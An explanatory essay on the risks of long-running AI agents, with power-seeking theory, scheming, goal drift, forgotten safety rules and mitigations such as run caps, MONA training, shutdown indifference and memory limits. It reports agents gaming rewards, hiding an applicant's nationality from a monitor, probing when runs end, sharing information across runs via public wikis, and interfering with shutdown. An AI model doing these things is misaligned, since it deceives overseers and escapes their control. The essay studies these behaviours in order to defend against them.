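An agent can complete a billing migration and still do harm, for example by deleting the old records before anyone has checked the new ones. Longer tasks may increase this danger in two largely separate ways. First, an agent that plans far ahead could benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, which might bring it into conflict with the people overseeing it. Second, even an agent without distant aims could lose track of its instructions during a long run, or take so many actions that reviewers miss a damaging one. The argument for the first risk is mostly theoretical, but researchers have observed several problems of the second kind in current agents.

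### Why distant goals could make power useful

Many goals are easier to reach with more money, tools and help from others, and an agent can pursue hardly any goal once it is switched off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists acquiring resources, persuading other agents and preserving one's existing goals as steps that serve many ends, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. These steps take effort now and bring benefits later, so they are more useful to an agent with a longer planning horizon. An agent with forty minutes to copy billing records would gain little from a larger budget, but one told to cut the firm's billing costs over five years could make good use of a larger budget, wider permissions and a guarantee that nobody would shut it down.

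Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this intuition into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, but a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the planning horizon. A reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.5, and about 90% as much if γ is 0.99.

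Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hall that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any room for good. The hall, the rooms and shutdown all have random rewards. Shutdown has one because some goals might favour it. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares shutdown with the hall, so it chooses shutdown half the time. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run compares shutdown with the best of the nine rooms, so it chooses shutdown only one time in ten.

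Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states, random or not, and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Roughly, if one choice gives an agent all the long-run options of another and some extra ones, it is the better choice under more of the shuffles. Shutdown usually leaves only the option of staying shut down, so for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is best under most shuffles.

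They also define the power an agent has in a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the discounted total reward the agent would earn from s if it chose perfectly. R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer affect, and E averages over the possible rewards. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

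These theorems cover only perfect decision-makers in a finite world. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but caution that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that people could redirect from one goal to another. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

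### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting shuffled goals reveals little about what a real agent will do. One of his examples, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If shutting down in the nine-room example instead took the agent to a dormitory with 90 beds, where it could lie in any bed forever, then by the same reasoning a far-sighted agent would choose the dormitory 90 times out of 99. A defender of the theorems could answer that a sensible agent would treat all the beds as equivalent, but then we also can't use the number of states to predict how the agent would value shutdown.

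Thorstad also objects that wanting some power is very different from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds no good argument that a wide range of agents would want power that much.

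Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Thorstad offers this as evidence that language models understand such limits, but it is weak evidence about agents, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does after hours of failing at a real task.

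Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little, since we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

The theorems are therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely a particular agent is to seek power. The objections do not refute the narrower claim that an agent that can advance its goal only while running stands to lose more from shutdown the further ahead it looks. Whether it would resist shutdown depends on what else it values and what it can do.

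### Goals that outlast the training episode

Developers train agents on tasks that end, so it isn't obvious why an agent would care about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines how training could produce goals that extend beyond the task. He uses "episode" to mean the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise, which may differ from the single attempt developers usually mean by the word.

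Training may not reliably remove goals that extend beyond the training session. Suppose a developer trains an agent in one-hour sessions to keep a database accurate. One version of the agent aims for the database to be accurate when the hour ends, and another aims for it to be accurate permanently. Both would usually earn the same score. Training would penalise the longer-term goal only if that goal lowered the agent's score within the hour, perhaps because the agent spent time on repairs that wouldn't help until next week.

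Carlsmith's main concern is what he calls scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a version in which a model with a long planning horizon does what its trainers want so that they don't modify its goals, then pursues those goals after training. A model that cared only about the current episode would have no reason to put off pursuing its goals until training ended.

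Carlsmith describes two ways a model might acquire a long-term goal during training. The goal might arise by chance and persist because the model performs well enough with it. Or, once the model understands how its training works, giving it a long-term goal might be the easiest way for training to raise its score, because a great many such goals would give it a reason to perform well.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why a model might not scheme. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which could lower the model's score. Training might also change the model's goals despite its good behaviour, which would defeat the purpose of scheming. In 2023, his personal estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has had standard training on varied long-horizon tasks. He suggests that training on shorter tasks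 might lower the risk, but expects developers to have incentives to train models to optimise over long periods.

Carlsmith points out that even a model that wants only its reward for the current episode might deceive people or try to escape their control to get it, especially if the episode is long.

### The proposal to ban capable long-term planners

In *Science*, Cohen and colleagues argue against the most capable long-term planners, starting with an agent that tries to maximise its reward. People control that reward and may at some point withhold it, so a sufficiently capable agent that plans far enough ahead could do better by taking control from them. Cohen and colleagues think agents with other long-term goals would have a similar incentive.

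They also doubt that tests would reveal the danger, since an agent that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until the test ends. If so, a developer can't build such an agent and establish its safety afterwards. They therefore want regulators to ban building such agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

Thorstad's objection to counting goals doesn't affect the first step of this argument, which concerns one particular goal. A more serious problem for that step is that trained agents may not want reward at all. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. Training might instead strengthen habits and interests that happened to earn reward, much as a child praised for playing the piano may come to love music rather than praise. Withholding reward would then give the agent much less reason to resist. The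 argument about testing holds up better because it applies to any agent that wants to hide a goal and can tell when people are testing it.

The proposal concerns how far ahead an agent plans, which can differ from how long it works. An agent can spend a week sorting a mailbox without any long-term aim. Training on short tasks could also produce long-term aims. For example, a developer might have a model write a ten-year business plan in ten minutes and score it on how well experts expect the plan to work. Carlsmith discusses using short episodes in this way to train for long-term goals.

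A time-out would also give limited protection against an agent that already had a distant aim. If the agent had the same aim in every run and its earlier steps had lasting effects, it could take a small step toward that aim each time. Some researchers have instead proposed training methods meant to keep models from having distant aims.

### Goal drift

An agent would need to be very persistent to pursue a hidden aim for months. In experiments, agents have shown almost the opposite tendency, gradually departing from the goals people gave them. This goal drift is hard to catch because it emerges from actions that each seem plausible at the time, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

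Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested for goal drift with a simulated investment fund. They instructed an agent to maximise profit, then sent it messages from stakeholders who were worried about the environment. No stock was both profitable and low-emission, so the agent couldn't satisfy both the instruction and the stakeholders. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. Once the agent has invested its whole budget, the score equals the share of money in the wrong stocks. Each experiment used ten different sequences of stocks and messages.

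Newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps of this pressure. Only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, clearly did. But several newer models struggled to recover when the researchers had them take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to maximising profit.

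A firm could create the same situation by giving a half-finished migration to a stronger model. The new model would read the record of the old model's work and might take the mistakes in it for normal practice.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents could change goals partway through a task. The instructions told the agent to minimise emissions until it passed a threshold, then maximise profit. In runs where GPT-4o-mini handled the switch and the next ten steps before a newer model took over, most of the newer models had higher drift scores after a 32-step emissions phase than after a 16-step one. They generally identified the change of goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell all the environmental stocks the fund already owned.

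When the researchers rewrote the original instructions after 15 steps, standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal, though the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. So an operator who notices a mistake halfway through a long run can't assume that editing the agent's instructions will correct it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

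Programming agents drift too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests in a row and an instruction to follow throughout. The code contained comments arguing against the instruction. In one test, agents were told to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check, and the comments argued for keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run.

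GPT-5 mini drifted toward more caution, but this is still a risk because anyone able to edit the code could plant such comments to override the owner's instructions. Agents can also drift away from caution. When comments claimed that personal details made the data more useful, Grok Code Fast 1 broke an instruction to anonymise user records. It sometimes said in its messages that it was exporting the data without anonymising it.

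Preventing drift could make other risks worse. Menon and colleagues observe that deception is currently less dangerous because agents can't pursue a goal steadily over a long run. If developers train agents to hold on to their goals, an agent with a harmful goal will also hold on to it.

### Safety rules that agents overlook

An agent can also keep working toward the right goal but forget a restriction on how to pursue it. Shen and colleagues built SCARBench to test whether agents still obey a safety rule when they resume a task. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After the conversation moves to other things, the user asks the agent to continue cleaning, and the benchmark records whether the agent deletes emails without asking.

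Shen and colleagues wrote 103 such scenarios, covering email, files, finance, calendars, network requests and scripts. They ran each scenario in four versions, with a short or long conversation before the task resumed, and with or without a reminder of the rule when it did. The rule stayed in the conversation history in every version, and nobody tried to trick the agent. The table shows how often five large models finished the task but broke the rule, averaged over five repetitions.

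| Model | Short history, reminder | Short history, no reminder | Long history, reminder | Long history, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

GPT-5.5 violated the rule when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule, but neither condition caused violations on its own. Shen and colleagues report a slightly lower rate for this model, 11.5% rather than 12.4%, because they count only cases in which it completed the matching task safely with a reminder.

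The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, or several thousand words, spread over 56 to 160 turns. An agent that works all day could produce far more text. The benchmark tested only one long length, so its results don't show whether the rate would keep rising in longer histories. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were also worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them specifically to remember helped.

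*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose an instruction. In "binding drift", the goal and the thing it refers to are both still in the text, but the model fails to connect them. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the model later reads. The SCARBench failures look more like binding drift, because the rule was always there to read. In the migration, an agent might still have the instruction "don't alter the archive" in its context but fail to recognise the folder it is about to tidy as the archive. If a summary of the earlier work left out the instruction, the agent could break it even with a very short context.

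### More chances to do lasting damage

A small chance of breaking a rule adds up over many opportunities, just as small errors add up over many steps. Shen and colleagues express this with a simple bound. Suppose that whenever the agent has an opportunity to break the rule, and hasn't yet done so, the chance that it will is at least ε. After n opportunities, the chance of at least one violation is at least

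1 − (1 − ε)^n

If ε, the chance of a violation at each opportunity, is 1%, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred opportunities is about 63%. If the opportunities never stop, a violation is certain eventually, unless the chance at each opportunity shrinks fast enough, for example because the agent becomes more careful as it goes.

The n in this formula counts opportunities to break the rule, not steps or turns. If the rule is to get approval before every deletion, a migration with 300 steps and two deletions has two opportunities. A clean-up job with ten steps and eight deletions has eight, so it carries a greater risk of an unapproved deletion despite being much shorter.

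This risk matters most for actions that nobody can undo. An agent can correct a wrong total later, but deleting the only copy of a customer's payment history does permanent damage. Shen and colleagues cite real cases of agents deleting emails without permission, damaging databases and removing files by mistake.

Harm can also come from a combination of steps. OpenAI explains that many safety controls judge one action at a time, and that every step of a long run can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. Suppose the migration agent copies some customer records to a temporary folder for testing, opens that folder to the program that loads the new database, and later gives a contractor's account access to the same program. Each step has a sensible purpose, and a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to object, but together they let the contractor read the customer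 records.

A person reading the whole run might notice the problem, but at a minute for each of the migration's 300 steps, the review would take five hours. The agent's run took only forty minutes, and an engineer could have done the whole job in eight hours. Reviews will take longer as agents take on longer jobs, because each run produces more output and people don't read any faster. Checking only the finished database would be much quicker, but the shared folder of customer records wouldn't appear there.

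### Separating length from other causes

Long tasks also tend to be harder, need more permissions and come with more complicated instructions. If one of these is the real cause of a risk, a task-length limit will reduce it only indirectly.

Unclear instructions explain some of what looks like drift. Menon and colleagues tried two versions of their instructions, only one of which said explicitly that the agent must use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. After taking over a run that had drifted, GPT-5 mini struggled to return to the right goal with the vaguer version but succeeded consistently with the explicit one. The explicit version helped most other models only slightly or not at all.

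Outside pressure also seems to matter more than the number of steps. In another of Saebo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini almost always broke an instruction that favoured useful data over privacy when comments in the code argued for privacy, and never broke it without them. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect. The agents also saw more of these comments as a run went on, so repeated persuasion may explain part of the apparent effect of length.

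Task difficulty can also matter more than length. Menon and colleagues repeated their takeover test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. The pressured runs lasted 45 steps instead of 30, yet only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over. The researchers think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

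A run can also be long because the task is hard, since an agent that can't solve a problem may keep trying increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the causes of a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI concluded from the incident that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended). A time-out would stop an agent stuck on such a task, but a clear instruction to report that the task looks impossible might also stop it.

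SCARBench gives the best evidence that length itself can cause harm, because it kept the task, the rule and the agent's permissions the same in every version. But a reminder removed nearly all of the extra risk for most of the models in the table. Length also adds directly to the reviewer's workload and gives an agent with the necessary access more opportunities to cause irreversible damage.

That access can change during a run. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks a long-running task can create new risks as the agent acquires new capabilities. Alabi argues that each change should prompt a reassessment of what the agent can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue. The firm could remove one serious risk from the migration by giving the agent a read-only copy of the old database,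 so that even a very long run couldn't damage the original records. This protection fails if the agent finds a way around the restriction, and a persistent agent has more time to look for one on a long run.

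## Choosing what to limit

A read-only copy of the old database limits what the agent can affect, however long it works. A limit on length can apply to the run, the agent's training, how far ahead it aims, or what it remembers between sessions. The firm can limit the run and the memory through its own harness, but the developer controls the training and, for the most part, the agent's aims.

### Capping the run

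The simplest limit is a maximum number of steps, tokens read and written, dollars spent or minutes elapsed, after which the harness ends the run. A cap on steps limits how many actions a reviewer has to read, but an agent can do a lot in one step by writing a program and running it. A cap on clock time includes the time such a program runs, but a faster model will do more before time runs out.

All of these caps reduce the risks that add up over a run, such as repeated chances to break a rule or increasingly drastic attempts at an impossible task. They don't prevent damage early in the run. Stopping an agent partway can also cause damage. For example, an agent that reaches the cap while moving invoices from one database to another may leave half of them in each.

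The firm could instead tell the agent how long to work and trust it to comply. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents keep to a requested duration on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, covering programming, office software, web research and machine learning. Each agent attempted each task three times in fresh sessions, with a different requested duration each time. These durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours. In the table, a miss is the factor by which a run was longer or shorter than requested, or by which a forecast was higher or lower than the real run time.

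| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Growth in run time when asked for 16 times as long | Typical miss when forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times | 3.8 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Running it in OpenAI's harness instead of Anthropic's changed these results only slightly, so the difference between the agents comes mainly from the models. The instruction was to work for "a full" period, so running over did not clearly violate it, and agents might respond better to a strict deadline. Even so, a company that needs a cap should enforce it in the harness.

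The firm shouldn't base the cap on the agent's own forecast either. If GPT-6 Astra predicted that the migration would take forty minutes, a typical error would put the actual time at about 14 minutes or nearly two hours. The harness's logs of similar jobs would be a better guide.

Run time is also a poor measure of effort. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify 158 of Astra's runs. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. Giving an agent about 16 times as much time improved its score on only about a quarter of the tasks.

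A clock-time cap fails if the agent can tamper with the timer or leave something running after the session ends. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept their timer outside the agents' working environment, where the agents couldn't change it. They also cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that had used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. The firm should therefore look for programs or scheduled jobs that outlast the run, and for a burst of hurried actions just before the cap.

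### Training on steps instead of outcomes

A developer can also change what training rewards. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argue for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They give the example of a system that advises a business. If a developer trains it on the returns that follow its decisions, it learns to make whatever decisions look good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges in advance to be good.

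Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. It works for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can wait for the outcome, and in the long term it should help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game the measure of success. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* describes MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) as a later version of the idea.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the method at Google DeepMind to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking. This is cheating that takes at least two steps, neither of which would be enough alone. Suppose a migration agent in training first writes a test that only counts rows, then fills the new table with blank rows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

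r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the episode, where r is the reward for a step and γ is the discount rate. The reward for passing the test therefore also reinforces the earlier decision to write a weak one.

MONA breaks this connection. The agent takes an action, and an overseer judges how useful it is for the rest of the task without seeing what actually follows. The overseer may be a person, another model or a fixed rule. The training algorithm adds this approval, r^A, to any immediate reward, r^I, and trains the agent to maximise

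r^I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r^A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

It repeats this for each action, and rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier ones. The agent can still learn to work over many steps, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's judgment. If the overseer can't tell a weak test from a strong one, the agent may still write a weak test, but training no longer favors weak tests.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

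In the second setting, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's decisions became much worse, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

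The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward. A fully myopic agent with good approval scores pushed in one box, as intended.

Both methods received the same step-by-step scores in these comparisons, so scoring each step is not enough if later rewards still shape earlier steps. The approval also has to be independent of what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten application, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the text.

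MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. An agent trained with MONA can still do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each point onward, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. They recommend against using MONA on current systems, whose cheating is usually still detectable, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

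MONA also leaves several risks in place. It can't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking. MONA also doesn't remove long-term goals that an agent may already have from other parts of its training.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published results for this setting. In the released data, a neural network cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath also re-ran a simpler version but did not repeat the full network training.

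Heath then replaced the perfect approval scores with ones from a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These runs used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, so the agents may have had too little training to do the task or to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about MONA's safety, but it shows that the method's usefulness depends on good approval scores. Those would be much harder to get for a billing migration than for a grid with two boxes.

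A developer can check for failure by holding back a better measure of success and not using it in training. In the programming experiment, ordinary training raised the training reward, but the agent still did poorly on the hidden tests. A growing gap between the training reward and the held-back measure would suggest that the agent has found a way to cheat, whichever training method the developer uses.

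### Shortening the aim

In theory, a designer can set an agent's planning horizon directly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that uses a model of the world to predict the next N steps and ignores everything later. It chooses the plan with the highest total reward over those steps and takes the plan's first action. It then makes a new N-step plan from the resulting situation, and can repeat this indefinitely.

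Such an agent never works to build a capability that would help only after more than N steps. Holtman argues that this makes its actions easier for people to interpret, and makes mistakes in its reward function about the distant future less dangerous. But the agent also skips useful work whose benefits come too late. If N were 20, an agent would have no reason to check the refund records at step 10 of the migration if the benefit appeared only at step 300, unless the designer rewarded the check itself.

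Holtman's design assumes that the planner is a separate part of the agent with an adjustable N. A language model has no such setting, so developers have to rely on training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a version of MONA that counts rewards over a limited number of steps and uses the overseer's approval for everything beyond them. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead made cheating more likely but helped the agent do the task when the approval scores were inaccurate. Even a strict limit doesn't rule out longer schemes, because an agent might set one up by accident and then find the last few steps within its horizon.

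Discounting future rewards can also make an agent's aims shorter-term, but developers rarely use it to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training software for these models sets the discount factor, γ, to 1, which means no discounting. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, a lower γ would mainly teach a model to finish sooner. *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting shortened agents' runs at all three levels of task difficulty it examined.

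Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step and the agent receives one reward when the migration passes its final check. A success after 200 steps is then worth about 2.7 times as much as a success after 300. If the extra hundred steps are careful checks, training will favour skipping them unless they multiply the chance of success by more than 2.7. Discounting could therefore make the agent careless without making its aims any safer.

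A different proposal would make an agent indifferent to when it is shut down, so that it has no reason to resist. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) uses "trajectory" to mean a possible course of an agent's life up to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

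Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between a short and a long trajectory, however much either one is improved. Valuing the two exactly equally isn't enough, because a slight improvement to the long one would then make the agent prefer to keep running. He proves that, under further conditions, an agent that meets his requirement ignores how likely each length is and tries to do well at whatever length it gets.

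Suppose a migration agent has a 50% chance of being shut down halfway. It would convert 10 tables by then, or 20 if it finished. It could put some effort into cutting that chance to 10%, but would then convert one table fewer either way.

| | Shut down halfway | Runs to the end | Expected number of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves shutdown alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Interferes with shutdown | 9 | 19 | 18 |

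An agent that maximises the expected number of tables would interfere with shutdown, but Thornley's agent wouldn't, because not interfering gives more tables at each length. The agent doesn't need good aims for this. Thornley argues that even an agent that wanted only to make paperclips wouldn't resist shutdown if it had these preferences.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained models to have these preferences. An agent faces the same situation 32 times and gets less reward for choosing a length it has often chosen. It can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can at that length.

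The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with this method, then gave them written choices like the one in the table. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the average probability of interfering with shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, interfering was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

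This is early evidence that the training has the intended effect, but a model that picks between written options is much simpler than an agent with access to real systems. The models also still had a substantial probability of choosing interference. Llama sometimes became unlikely to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its results at every length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the study's measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best possible performance at the same length. The measure therefore doesn't count work lost to short runs, which would matter a great deal to the firm.

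Thornley's proposal would not limit an agent's ambitions or make it work for a shorter time. An agent could still do harm before anyone shut it down, or create other agents that lacked its indifference. In a comment on the study, one of its authors concedes that the preferences alone don't rule this out, but expects such attempts to be easy to notice, since an agent indifferent to shutdown wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them.

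One check is to tell an agent to stop partway through a task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns the record of any earlier run into such a test by inserting a shutdown request. The agent can verify that the request is genuine before deciding whether to halt. The firm could use the record of a past migration and see whether the agent stops or argues that it should finish first. An agent that recognises the test might behave better than usual, so the study also measures how recognisable its tests are.

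### Why a time cap doesn't limit the planning horizon

Holtman's agent that plans N steps ahead has no limit on its run time. If each step took a second and N were 10, it could work for a year without planning more than ten seconds ahead.

Another of Holtman's agents does the opposite. It stops after a fixed number of steps, when someone presses a stop button, or when its expected success rises above a set level, which may be a sign that its abilities have grown dangerously fast. But it plans in an imaginary world where none of these stops exist and it can run forever. It might run for one minute and choose every action for its effects years later.

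Holtman deliberately designs the agent to plan as if nothing can stop it, so it has no direct reason to disable the stop button. It may still have indirect reasons. In Holtman's example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips considers threatening people so that they will help. It might first block access to the stop button to make the threat more convincing. Holtman recommends several independent safeguards, since no single one can reduce the risk to zero.

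A time cap limits only how long the agent can act in one session. Carlsmith suggests that developers use shorter tasks in training, but a customer who adds a one-hour cap to a finished model doesn't change the model's goals.

### Restricting memory

If an agent starts every session with no memory of the last one, it can't easily continue a plan or build on a mistaken belief from an earlier session. The harness can delete everything between sessions, or pass on only a short note that a person has approved. This could reduce the goal drift that Menon and colleagues found in models that took over another model's run.

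Wiping an agent's memory leaves its errors in files and databases, and tests by Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that it can make them harder to correct. It can also make the agent worse at judging how long it has worked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished task had taken them. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.07 with the record intact, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues. An agent that has to keep to a budget over several sessions therefore needs the harness to report how much of the budget it has used.

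A short note can also carry hidden information. In the loan experiment, the first step passed only a rewritten application to the second, and the monitor checked every word the agent wrote, but the agent still passed on the applicant's nationality. Agents may also store information outside the harness's memory. Von Arx and colleagues reported that the agents in their investigation had used public wikis to share information between runs. The firm's agent could similarly leave comments in code or text in an unused database field.

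A firm can check for hidden messages with the kind of test Farquhar and colleagues used on the loans. It changes one fact that the note isn't supposed to convey, has the agent write the note again, and gives the two versions to fresh sessions. If sessions given different versions behave differently over several repetitions, the note is probably carrying that fact in some form. The firm can also compare the agent's working environment before and after each session to find text that the job didn't require. This comparison covers only places the firm can see, so the agent shouldn't have permission to write to public websites during the migration.

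### Rules in force in 2026

No law in force in 2026 appears to set a maximum run time for AI agents in general or to require a person to check on them at fixed intervals. Cohen and colleagues have proposed banning capable long-term planners, and Osogami has proposed limiting consecutive actions.

Some existing laws require human involvement because of what a system does. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Neither law limits how long or for how many steps a system may run before a person checks its work.

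AI companies leave much of the choice to their customers. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed their benchmarks' time limits and let agents in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex decide when to stop. Some runs lasted several hours, so neither product imposes a short limit in every set-up.

### The four limits applied to the migration

The table shows how each limit could apply to the billing migration.

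| Limit | Use in the migration | Risk reduced | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The harness stops the agent after one hour | Endless attempts at an impossible task, and more actions than anyone can review | Wrong amounts or deleted records within the hour |
| Training | The firm chooses an agent whose developer trained it with MONA | Weak tests written to make later steps easier to pass | Cheating in one step, and errors the overseer approved |
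| Aim | The firm chooses an agent trained to plan only a short way ahead or to be indifferent to shutdown | Long-term schemes or resistance to being stopped, depending on the training | Ordinary mistakes, and harm before shutdown |
| Memory | Each session starts with only an approved note | Mistaken beliefs and hidden plans carried over from earlier sessions | Errors already in the database, and messages hidden in the note or files |

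The firm can't yet count on finding an agent trained in either of the two ways. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA yet, and the experiments on indifference to shutdown used small models. In practice, the firm can choose a cap, a memory rule or both.

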